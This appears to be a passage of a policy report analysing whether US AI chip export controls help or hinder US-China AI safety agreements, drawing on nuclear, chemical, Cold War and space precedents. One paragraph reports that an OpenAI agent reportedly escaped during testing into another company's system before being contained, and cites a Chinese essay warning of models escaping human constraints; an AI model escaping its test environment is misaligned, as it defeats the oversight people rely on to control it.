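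International institutions are beginning to divide along the same lines as the supply chain. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. A government that joins one group for its technology may end up discussing safety mainly with the other members of that group. American and Chinese officials would then have fewer places to meet regularly, though their governments could still reach an agreement.

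### Other explanations

Taiwan may explain the good atmosphere of late 2026 better than US chip policy does. Trump had called arms sales to the island a very good negotiating chip, and in September a package worth more than $14 billion was still stuck in a White House review, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank. The United States was therefore holding back arms sales of the kind that had led China to suspend the arms-control talks in 2024. EconoTimes reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Shenzhen three days after the new chip curbs, pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. This fits the idea that China is more sensitive about Taiwan than about chips, though the pledge contained no new arms-control agreement.

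Trade gave both presidents another reason to keep meeting. They were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their truce was due to expire in January 2027. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. On this view, the prospect of more controls gave China a reason to keep talking, which would also explain why it responded to the November curbs by threatening countermeasures and asking for talks instead of calling off the summit.

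American opposition to global rules probably best explains why the talks have produced so little. Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noticed the same contradiction in September, when American officials were discussing safeguards that their president rejected in public. Trump may be willing to accept private arrangements with Xi that he would never accept from an international body. Even then, Bessent would be negotiating for a president who dislikes most of what a serious safety agreement would contain.

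Growing fear of AI also encourages cooperation. Xiao describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into a system belonging to the American company Hugging Face, and how people contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance warning that leading models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

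*Qiushi* is written for the party's own officials, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners would be. But it does not set out China's negotiating position, and Chinese leaders may want to be seen taking the danger seriously while their companies race ahead. The essay appeared in the same month as the remote-access curbs, which evidently did not stop people close to the Chinese leadership from treating loss of control as a real problem.

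This growing fear makes the effect of the controls especially hard to measure. The two countries talked more about AI in 2026 than in 2025, even though the United States added new restrictions. The controls may have done no harm, or they may have done considerable harm that rising fear of AI more than offset. In the second case, the two governments would have got further without the controls. Seven meetings, most of them between the same two presidents, are not enough evidence to tell which is true.

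It would be more informative if one government cancelled a technical exchange that both had already scheduled and cited a new chip rule as the reason. The incident channel is also a modest test, because officials could agree on its staffing and reporting threshold without giving away valuable technology. If they fail to agree while trade talks go well, the chip controls might be part of the reason. But lack of interest in Washington or Beijing would be at least as likely an explanation.

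## What happened with earlier controls on dangerous technology?

Governments restricted nuclear, chemical, biological and space technology long before they restricted AI chips, and the states they shut out complained in much the same terms as China does now. Rivals still agreed to treaties and inspections in some of these cases, but in others they lost contacts that had made both sides safer.

### Nuclear supply

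Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India refused to sign, and in 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

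*The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that seven supplier governments concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) explains that India's nuclear test mattered to Moscow because the Soviets had given China nuclear help from 1955, then grew alarmed at Mao Zedong's ambitions and cancelled the cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore ran this control together despite their Cold War rivalry, whereas China has no say in the American chip rules.

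Excluded states saw nuclear controls as a way for a club of states to protect its privileges. This criticism came from both India and Pakistan, which agree on little else about nuclear policy. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the treaty system "nuclear apartheid". *Primer* (2016), in the Indian magazine Governance Now, describes the suppliers as a "nuke cabal" formed to keep India out. Qazi, writing in a Pakistani strategic studies journal, calls them a cartel.

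The word "cartel" is only partly accurate. The supplier governments make the rules without giving their customers a vote, but they compete to sell reactors, whereas a cartel limits supply to raise prices. The stronger complaint concerns Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a country can keep all its treaty promises and still find that nobody will sell it a uranium enrichment plant. The suppliers reply that a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Both sides can cite Iran, which built enrichment facilities in secret while belonging to the treaty.

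In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it promised not to pass on sensitive technology and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and it opened more of its civilian reactors to inspectors. The United States, which wanted India as a partner, had lobbied hard for the exemption. Pakistan wanted the same terms but did not get them. China later sold Pakistan more reactors over the objections of other suppliers.

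India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules probably made its reactors safer from misuse. It also gave a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty many of the benefits that others had received for giving up nuclear weapons, which made the rules seem to depend on friendship.

Surprisingly, much of the cooperation survived the resentment. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors still work in most of those with nuclear facilities. Even India, while locked out of most nuclear trade, joined the 1986 convention that was drafted within months of the Chernobyl disaster and requires countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents. India agreed to share warnings with the states that excluded it, while still refusing to accept their limits. Resentment may explain only a small part of that refusal, since India bordered a nuclear-armed China.

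### Chemical and biological exports

In 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients legally through commercial channels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). In 1985, 15 participants formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls on these ingredients, and they later added biological agents and equipment. The Australia Group (2026) now has 42 countries and the European Union as members, and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

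Countries outside the Australia Group complain that its membership criteria are too strict and that a rejection amounts to an accusation of seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, add that they have already given up these weapons in binding treaties. Iran became one of the group's most persistent critics, although the group was formed in response to Iraq's use of gas on Iranian soldiers.

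The critics' main legal argument rests on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Under it, members promise to share biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes and to avoid hampering each other's economic development. Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. If a supplier cites Article III in refusing to sell a fermenter, the buyer can object under Article X.

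The convention has no inspectors. The Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026), a government fact sheet, says that the lack of formal verification has limited its effectiveness. The weakness was serious, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. From 1995 to 2001 members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. Several non-aligned countries wanted it to include stronger promises to share technology and limits on the Australia Group's controls. Western members resisted because they thought the controls were useful and did not want a treaty body challenging their decisions.

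The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials' main objections were that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The quarrel over Article X had used up much time and goodwill, but the United States might well have rejected the protocol even if it had never mentioned exports.

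Technology sharing and verification are still tied together. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists cooperation under Article X and verification in a single mandate, along with five other topics. Because the members work by consensus, a country that wants more technology can hold up inspections until it gets some. The dispute over technology can also give cover to a country that simply dislikes inspections.

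The Australia Group also controls exports related to chemical weapons, and non-aligned countries disliked those controls too. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the group's members promised to review the controls with the aim of removing them for countries that complied with the treaty. They never abolished the controls, but the promise helped to get the treaty, which came into force in 1997. The treaty has an inspectorate with access to military and industrial sites. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so joining brings a commercial benefit.

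Resentment of the Australia Group therefore can't by itself explain why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Biology is harder to inspect, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of a pathogen and then destroy the evidence. The chemical treaty also required much more of powerful states. The United States and Russia had to destroy the world's two largest declared stockpiles, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, but inspectors could investigate and say who was responsible.

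### Trade with the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It met in Paris, had no founding treaty, and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses that its members would not freely sell to communist countries. The lists included computers and advanced machine tools. Soviet officials complained of discrimination and economic warfare. They had a point, because the members were fairly open about wanting to keep the Soviet bloc technologically behind.

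CoCom was still operating when the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in 1972 to limit their long-range missiles, and in 1987 to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles. The 1987 treaty let each side station inspectors at the other's missile factories. In 1988 the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later arms-control agreements.

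The Soviet Union broke off talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983 to protest against the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany, not against the Western export controls coordinated through CoCom. President Carter had himself done more damage to arms control in 1980. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he tightened technology exports and asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a new arms treaty, which it never approved. The invasion prompted both measures. The chip rules and the thin results of the AI talks may also share a cause.

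The closest cooperation began as the Cold War ended. In 1991 Congress voted money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and the next year the directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits. CoCom did not close until March 1994, though it had relaxed many of its rules by then. In the following years, American specialists helped their former enemies secure and count plutonium.

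This history suggests that chip controls need not rule out an AI agreement. CoCom's export controls were openly hostile to the Soviet Union, yet they lasted over forty years alongside some of the most demanding safety cooperation in history. But the first treaty came fourteen years after the controls began, and only after the Cuban missile crisis. By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities despite CoCom, so each side had something to gain from limits on the other. Russia was also nearly bankrupt when it accepted nuclear security help in the 1990s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that he expected to find similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex and did not.

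### American laboratories and China

Hecker ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. In 1994 he led a delegation to its Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, and the US government approved a programme of exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. The State Department limited the programme to narrow topics, mainly non-proliferation and systems to guard and account for nuclear materials. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week in Beijing demonstrating such a system to Chinese officials.

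A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, formed to investigate American satellite companies, went on to accuse China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads. The public version of its report appeared in May 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, China's foreign ministry replied that the country had "never stolen any nuclear secrets". China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and American officials discouraged their own scientists from seeking it.

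The espionage was probably real. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information that probably sped up its work, though the panel thought China had used it more to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. But the panel also saw value in scientific contacts and wanted a separate assessment of them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) maintained that elaborate controls had protected secrets from the start of the exchange, and called its suspension a setback for arms control. Livermore was defending its own programme, as Hecker is, so their praise is somewhat weaker evidence.

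The attempt to restart the exchange failed over a few words. In 2004 a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker's Chinese contacts told him that the general would not give way because the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report and concluded that the country's celebrated bomb-makers were thieves. Some of these scientists felt that even their families doubted them. The accusation was made largely for an American audience, but it humiliated the people whose cooperation the United States needed.

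Civilian cooperation did better. American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a nuclear security training centre jointly planned by the two governments opened in Beijing in 2016. The Chinese weapons laboratories mostly did not take part, though they continued to work with their Russian counterparts.

It is hard to say how much safety was lost. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China's warheads lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Chinese specialists had earlier asked about permissive action links, the locks the United States had described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but Washington would not share them. China conducted tests in the 1990s to make its warheads safer and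 may have got help with the locks from Russia. The United States certainly lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese weapons programme.

### Space

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment. Without special clearance, NASA and the White House science office may not spend money on bilateral cooperation with China, and NASA may not host Chinese visitors. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, a defender argues that the Chinese military is intertwined with the country's space programme, and a critic replies that existing export rules already protect sensitive technology. Chinese officials blame the law for the lack of regular cooperation. Bian Zhigang of China's space agency said in 2024 that Washington should remove it if it really wanted such cooperation, according to PBS's *China says U.S. should remove obstacles to allow scientists of all nations*.

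The amendment makes it awkward to discuss even how to avoid satellite collisions. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said that for years his agency could contact its Chinese counterpart only by crude means such as email. If two satellites looked likely to collide, NASA would tell the Chinese not to move theirs while it moved its own. It often got no reply, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway. In early October 2025 the Chinese agency sent NASA such a warning for the first time, and Drew's office held a small celebration, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*.

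American law was only part of the problem, since it didn't prevent China from answering emails. China may have become more willing to communicate because it was launching large satellite constellations of its own and had more to lose. The two countries had also exchanged orbit data for their Mars probes at American request, according to SpaceWar. Narrow safety contacts could continue despite the ban, but only if officials found a way around it.

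A similar ban may soon reach AI researchers. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule, due to start in December, that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to all federally funded science (Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026)). Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and some of these papers are about AI safety. The proposed rule could end much of this collaboration, which chip rules don't restrict.

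### What made the difference?

The cases differ in four ways that could matter for AI.

| Control | Treaty on the danger | Benefits for accepting limits | Same limits for the powerful | Safety kept apart from trade and other disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply | Yes | Peaceful technology | No, five states keep weapons | Mostly |
| Chemical exports | Yes, with inspections | Easier trade | Yes | Mostly |
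| Biological exports | Yes, without inspections | Promised but disputed | Yes | No |
| CoCom | Separate arms treaties | None from CoCom | In the arms treaties, roughly | Yes |
| Laboratory and space limits on China | None specific to them | None | No | No |

Keeping technology controls separate from safety talks is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Cooperation did worst in the biological talks, where members bargained over technology and inspections together, and in American dealings with China, where the restrictions applied to the safety contacts themselves. CoCom's members, by contrast, never asked arms negotiators to settle which computers the Soviets could buy. But governments that badly want an agreement will try to protect the talks from other quarrels, so separation may be partly a result of wanting to cooperate. Five cases are too few to show which came first.

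Equal treatment seems to matter less for export controls than for limits on weapons. Countries accepted an unequal nuclear treaty because they feared their neighbours' bombs more than they minded the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers. But when the superpowers limited their own missiles or gave up chemical weapons, they accepted broadly the same obligations. An AI agreement that limited what China could train while leaving American companies free would not closely resemble any of the earlier controls that worked, unless China were given something in return, as the non-nuclear states were.

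Members also have to believe they will receive the benefits. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped recruit members, but the Indian exemption and the refusals to sell enrichment technology made it look less reliable. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promised so much in such general terms that members have argued about it for fifty years.

### Where AI differs

A government refused AI chips has many more angry constituents to answer to than one refused a centrifuge. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI spans virtually every sector, including finance, healthcare and defence. By contrast, a country that cannot buy a reactor can burn coal or build wind turbines, and very few businesses need nerve-gas ingredients. Nuclear suppliers could also tell civilian from military use fairly well by counting plutonium, whereas inspectors have no equally good test for chips.

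Chips also go out of date much faster than nuclear equipment. A centrifuge built to a 1970s design still enriches uranium, whereas a data centre may need new chips after a few years. Officials faced the same problem with earlier controls on computers. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell civilian customers in China, India or Russia a computer rated above 7,000 million operations per second. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 million. A promise of access to chips could lose most of its value within a few years unless suppliers kept renewing it, and each renewal would give them another chance to ask for something. A state denied chips also falls behind sooner than one denied reactors, so it has less time to find out whether the supplier's intentions are good.

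The largest gap is legal. The nuclear treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to make a bomb, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. The chemical and biological treaties ban weapons by their purpose, which is vaguer but still gives suppliers a shared rule to cite. No treaty specifies which AI systems nobody may build. Until governments agree on one, perhaps along the lines of the bargain Belfield proposes, an official who refuses a chip licence on safety grounds is enforcing one country's opinion about what is dangerous, and the buyer has no treaty under which to show that it has done nothing wrong.

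## Could controls make a safety agreement more likely despite the resentment?

Some supporters of chip controls accept that China resents the controls but think they make a safety agreement more likely. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, makes this case. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2023 but now thinks the United States should consider trading them away.

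### The case for pressure

A country with a lead in AI can be careful without falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese and American developers are nearly level, they will rush out models without proper testing, and their governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its controls. Anthropic would profit from holding back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

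An American lead might also give China a reason to bargain. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will not accept serious limits while it thinks it can catch up. He wants "maximum pressure" through tighter controls, alongside a dialogue confined to safety. He expects that if China fell 18 or 24 months behind, it would fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own development in return for modest limits on America's. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent similarly doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

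Control of the chip supply could then help to enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that states that secured uranium could enforce rules and negotiate treaties. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, are much keener than McGuire on reassuring Beijing, but they also expect the two countries to verify their promises by tracking computing power. Tracking is easier when a few known companies make nearly all the chips.

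Some advocates of controls add that the controls have already harmed relations with China. They argue that China has been subject to them since 2022 and that lifting them would not by itself end its resentment, so the United States should relax them only as part of an agreement, just as countries disarm under a treaty and not before it.

### Why pressure might backfire

Critics think the US uses up its leverage over China by denying it chips. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that the controls only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of American chips, which brings Huawei more customers and leads it to invest more in competing chips.

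The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he adds that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if an agreement relies on chips that report how people use them. China would have to let foreigners whose motives it already suspects check its hardware. A social media account linked to Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

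Mallaby told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and that China could hardly see them otherwise. He would not drop them unilaterally, but thinks loosening them would be "worth considering" as part of a safety deal.

People who want stricter controls raise a different objection. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, called the sale of H200 chips a concession that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations. If Washington relaxes a control in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, it can't offer the same relief again in return for inspections.

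### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from 2026 put China between six and nine months behind the United States. McGuire said eight months in May and six to eight in July. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said about six (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. But *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cites a Stanford report to suggest that China is erasing the American lead, and quotes a researcher who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

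The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Chinese company Moonshot said that its Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A company advertising its model may choose tests on which it does well, and a model can be close to the leaders at ordinary office work but further behind at hacking. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies give only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

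People also disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby argued that a lead of three to six months matters little, because companies and armies take longer than that to put a model to use. McGuire replied that nobody could make up a gap of 18 to 24 months that way. He has also written that AI doubles in capability every four months. At that rate, a country six months behind has models about a third as capable as the leader's (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8), and a country 24 months behind has models one sixty-fourth as capable (2⁶ = 64). Capability isn't a single quantity, but the arithmetic shows why both men can accept similar estimates of the gap and draw opposite conclusions.

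There is some evidence that a lead in AI can improve safety. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. They would have had less time to fix them if a Chinese company had published an equally capable model the same week.

But each delay uses up some of the lead. An eight-month lead would allow one eight-month pause or four two-month delays, or more if the delays also slowed China. They might, because Chinese developers catch up partly by distilling American models, and they cannot distil a model that nobody outside the company can use.

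The American government has not promised to use its lead this way, and could instead use it to go faster. Its dialogue with China includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). So far, the decision to be careful has rested mostly with companies that are racing each other.

### Can China replace American chips?

China makes few advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) estimates that Huawei produced 805,000 in 2025. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that US rules keep from China. By its own plans, it would not have a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027.

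Estimates of China's share of computing power differ mostly because they use different denominators. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire says that in 2026 China will produce about 2% as much as American firms, including Google and Amazon, which have their own chips. Sullivan also put China's output at 4% of Nvidia's, but thought smuggling and remote access raised China's effective share to nearly 40%.

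If Sullivan is right, about nine-tenths of China's advanced computing power comes from smuggled or rented chips, and halving that supply would cut China's effective share from 40% to 22%. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, so the November 2026 curbs on remote access could hurt Chinese developers more than any earlier rule did.

Huawei's production can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia tripled its output in a year, Huawei could make 50% more computing power and still see its share fall from 4% to 2%. It would be further behind Nvidia but closer to supplying enough chips for one dangerous model, especially as training becomes more efficient. This helps explain why McGuire expects the controls to have more effect each year, while China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* warns that the chance to cooperate will shrink. The United States may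 be gaining leverage over who leads in AI while losing leverage over whether China can build dangerous AI at all.

Chinese developers evidently need more chips. AI Frontiers reports that they trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying them with controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to get the rules relaxed, but Chinese officials who call the controls useless may want the same thing.

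Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters with the example of DeepSeek, which made a strong model cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Anthropic replies that finding such improvements also takes computing power. The shortage has probably slowed Chinese developers by months without stopping them. In four years the controls have produced nothing close to a 24-month lead, but McGuire can fairly say that nobody has tried them without large loopholes.

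Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry may depend on what they restrict. A ban on finished chips brings Huawei customers, while a ban on memory and manufacturing equipment limits what Huawei can make for them. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the host Jordan Schneider suggests that without controls China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would be further along than Intel is today.

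Beijing's requests fit this distinction. Its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200. But in August 2025 they asked Washington to relax curbs that kept Chinese firms from making their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Before the May 2026 summit they attacked a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. So the United States probably has more bargaining power with equipment than with finished chips. But equipment is also the riskiest thing to trade, because if China could make its own chips, it would no longer need American ones.

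### Would both governments sign?

McGuire's argument explains why China might want an agreement, but the United States has to want one too. The illustrative numbers below show how much each government values equal limits on AI development, and how much it values going without them.

| | Equal limits | No agreement, small American lead | No agreement, large American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 4 | 7 |
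| China | 5 | 6 | 3 |

China refuses an agreement when the American lead is small because it hopes to catch up. If the lead is large, China would sign, but the United States refuses because it is winning. Pressure that widens the lead therefore only changes which government refuses. If both governments fear a catastrophe enough to value having no agreement three points lower, they both prefer the limits, whatever the size of the lead.

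A large lead could help if the numbers were different, for example if Washington cared more about safety than Beijing did. But the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by the time the two superpowers first limited them in 1972. Sullivan said in October that he did not think China was ready to agree on "pacing the frontier". Trump isn't ready either, since he has resisted new guardrails to preserve the American lead.

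A growing lead could also provoke threats of sabotage, which would be worse than a refusal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state facing a rival's bid for AI dominance to threaten to sabotage the rival's projects by hacking or even attacking data centres. They think this could deter such bids and keep the peace, but they do not assume the weaker side would simply negotiate.

Enforcement is similarly one-sided. McGuire expects China to comply because superior American AI would catch it cheating, but that would not assure China that the United States was complying. Smuggling makes enforcement harder because it brings chips into China that appear in no honest record, while records of legal sales would at least give inspectors a place to start.

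### Has Washington offered chips for safety?

No such offer seems to be on the public record. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that in 2024 China sent foreign policy experts to Geneva to seek the lifting of the controls, while the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The United States rejected a swap of chips for safety measures then, and Singer thinks it should reject one again.

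Washington has relaxed its chip controls for reasons other than safety. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the administration presented the return of H20 sales as a bargaining chip, and interprets the move as an admission that China's pressure over critical minerals had worked. In May 2026 the United States cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese companies shortly after Trump met Xi, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. China made no known safety commitment in return.

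The United States has not properly tested McGuire's plan either. After the remote-access curbs, Bessent said the right restrictions were in place (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)), while licensed H200 sales remained legal. The country has therefore tried neither maximum pressure nor a bargain, and the critics are right that it has used up some of its leverage on trade.

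The H20 and H200 sales are also the closest thing to a test of whether lifting controls restores trust, though they are a poor test of an offer tied to safety. China largely turned the chips down, which seems to suggest that lifting controls achieves nothing, but Washington was openly charging for the relief and boasting that it would make China dependent.

Reversing the controls may still help after they have damaged trust. Share prices fell sharply after Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025 and partly recovered when he paused them, even though investors now knew what he might do. Trust may partly recover in the same way. The observer in the earlier example put the probability that the controller was motivated by safety at 0.14. Suppose a safety-motivated controller would offer to relax its controls in return for inspections with a probability of 0.6, and any other controller with a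 probability of 0.2. The offer would raise the observer's estimate to about 0.33, which is still low but is about the level at which the observer would accept a limit backed by early detection.

### Facts and values

Two factual questions matter most for policy: how soon AI becomes dangerous and how soon China can do without American chips.

| | China needs imports for many years | China soon makes enough chips |
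|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI within a few years | Keep tight controls, use the time for testing, and start talks now | Trade relief for inspections before the leverage expires |
| Dangerous AI in a decade or more | Negotiate patiently and relax controls in stages | Relax most controls on finished chips and rebuild contacts |

Anthropic expects AI that transforms the world by 2028. Ding replies that the dates in such forecasts keep getting pushed back, and that electricity took decades to change armies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he thinks the downside of pushing China towards self-sufficiency matters more. His history is persuasive about economies and armies but less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal with a model that finds software vulnerabilities needn't wait for an economy to adapt. The top row of the table therefore seems the safer guide for cyberattacks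 and engineered pandemics, even if Ding is right about the balance of power.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Anthropic believes that democracies should set the rules for AI and regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger in itself, so it would have reason to support controls even if they ruled out an agreement. Mallaby worries more about criminals and terrorists using published Chinese models, which an American lead does little to prevent. For him, a deal that kept the most dangerous models off the internet could justify a smaller American lead.

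Sullivan holds parts of both views. He wanted the largest possible lead in 2022 and still values having one, but he now calls avoiding a race to the bottom on safety perhaps the most important race. He also rejects Senator Ted Cruz's view that killer robots would be better if they were American. Anyone who agrees with Sullivan about the robots should judge the controls mainly by whether they make either country more careful, but Cruz's view gives a reason to keep the controls even if they have no such effect.

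## Can controls be designed so that other states accept them as safety measures?

A government can improve a control on all five features that foreigners use to judge its motives. Most improvements require giving up some speed or secrecy, and some would make the control less effective against the danger.

### Seven changes to the rules

A rule could target dangerous conduct or capability instead of nationality, for example by refusing chips to anyone who trains very large models without safety tests. Belfield would set the limit in training compute, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revising the limit whenever capability tests show that a new model matches the previous best with less compute. If the new model needed a third as much, regulators might cut the limit by two thirds. Governments would have to agree on the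 tests, which is slow, and evaders can learn from a published limit how much they can get away with.

Belfield proposes binding domestic developers as well. They would notify their own government before large training runs and submit risk assessments, and the government would stop any company that refused from accumulating large numbers of chips. An American developer would then face conditions like those on a foreign one. These duties would slow the controlling state's own companies. The state would also have to give up some secrecy, because foreigners would want evidence that regulators enforced the rules at home.

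Advance notice, published reasons and a right of appeal would improve consultation. Anthropic and four members of Congress asked for some of these measures after the June order. Where notice would encourage stockpiling or draw attention to a jailbreak, a government could act first, then publish its reasons within two weeks or let the order lapse. Appeals are harder to arrange in the United States, where export control law largely exempts licensing decisions from ordinary court review, so a Malaysian company that is refused a licence mainly has to appeal to the agency that refused it.

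Several states could also issue licences jointly, as CoCom's members did when they agreed on exceptions to their embargo, or leave licensing to an international agency like the one Belfield hopes for. Joint decisions guarantee consultation among the members and make it harder for one of them to sell a waiver, but they take longer and give more officials a chance to leak. If all the members were American allies, China would probably see the same ban, backed by more states.

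Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. It would begin with a registry giving every chip its own identity number, and later add random audits. States that accepted limits would get access to chips in return, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. Access would depend on a state's regulation rather than its nationality, so any government could try to qualify. The supplier state would have to open its own industry to inspectors and keep selling to a rival that qualified, even when it would rather not.

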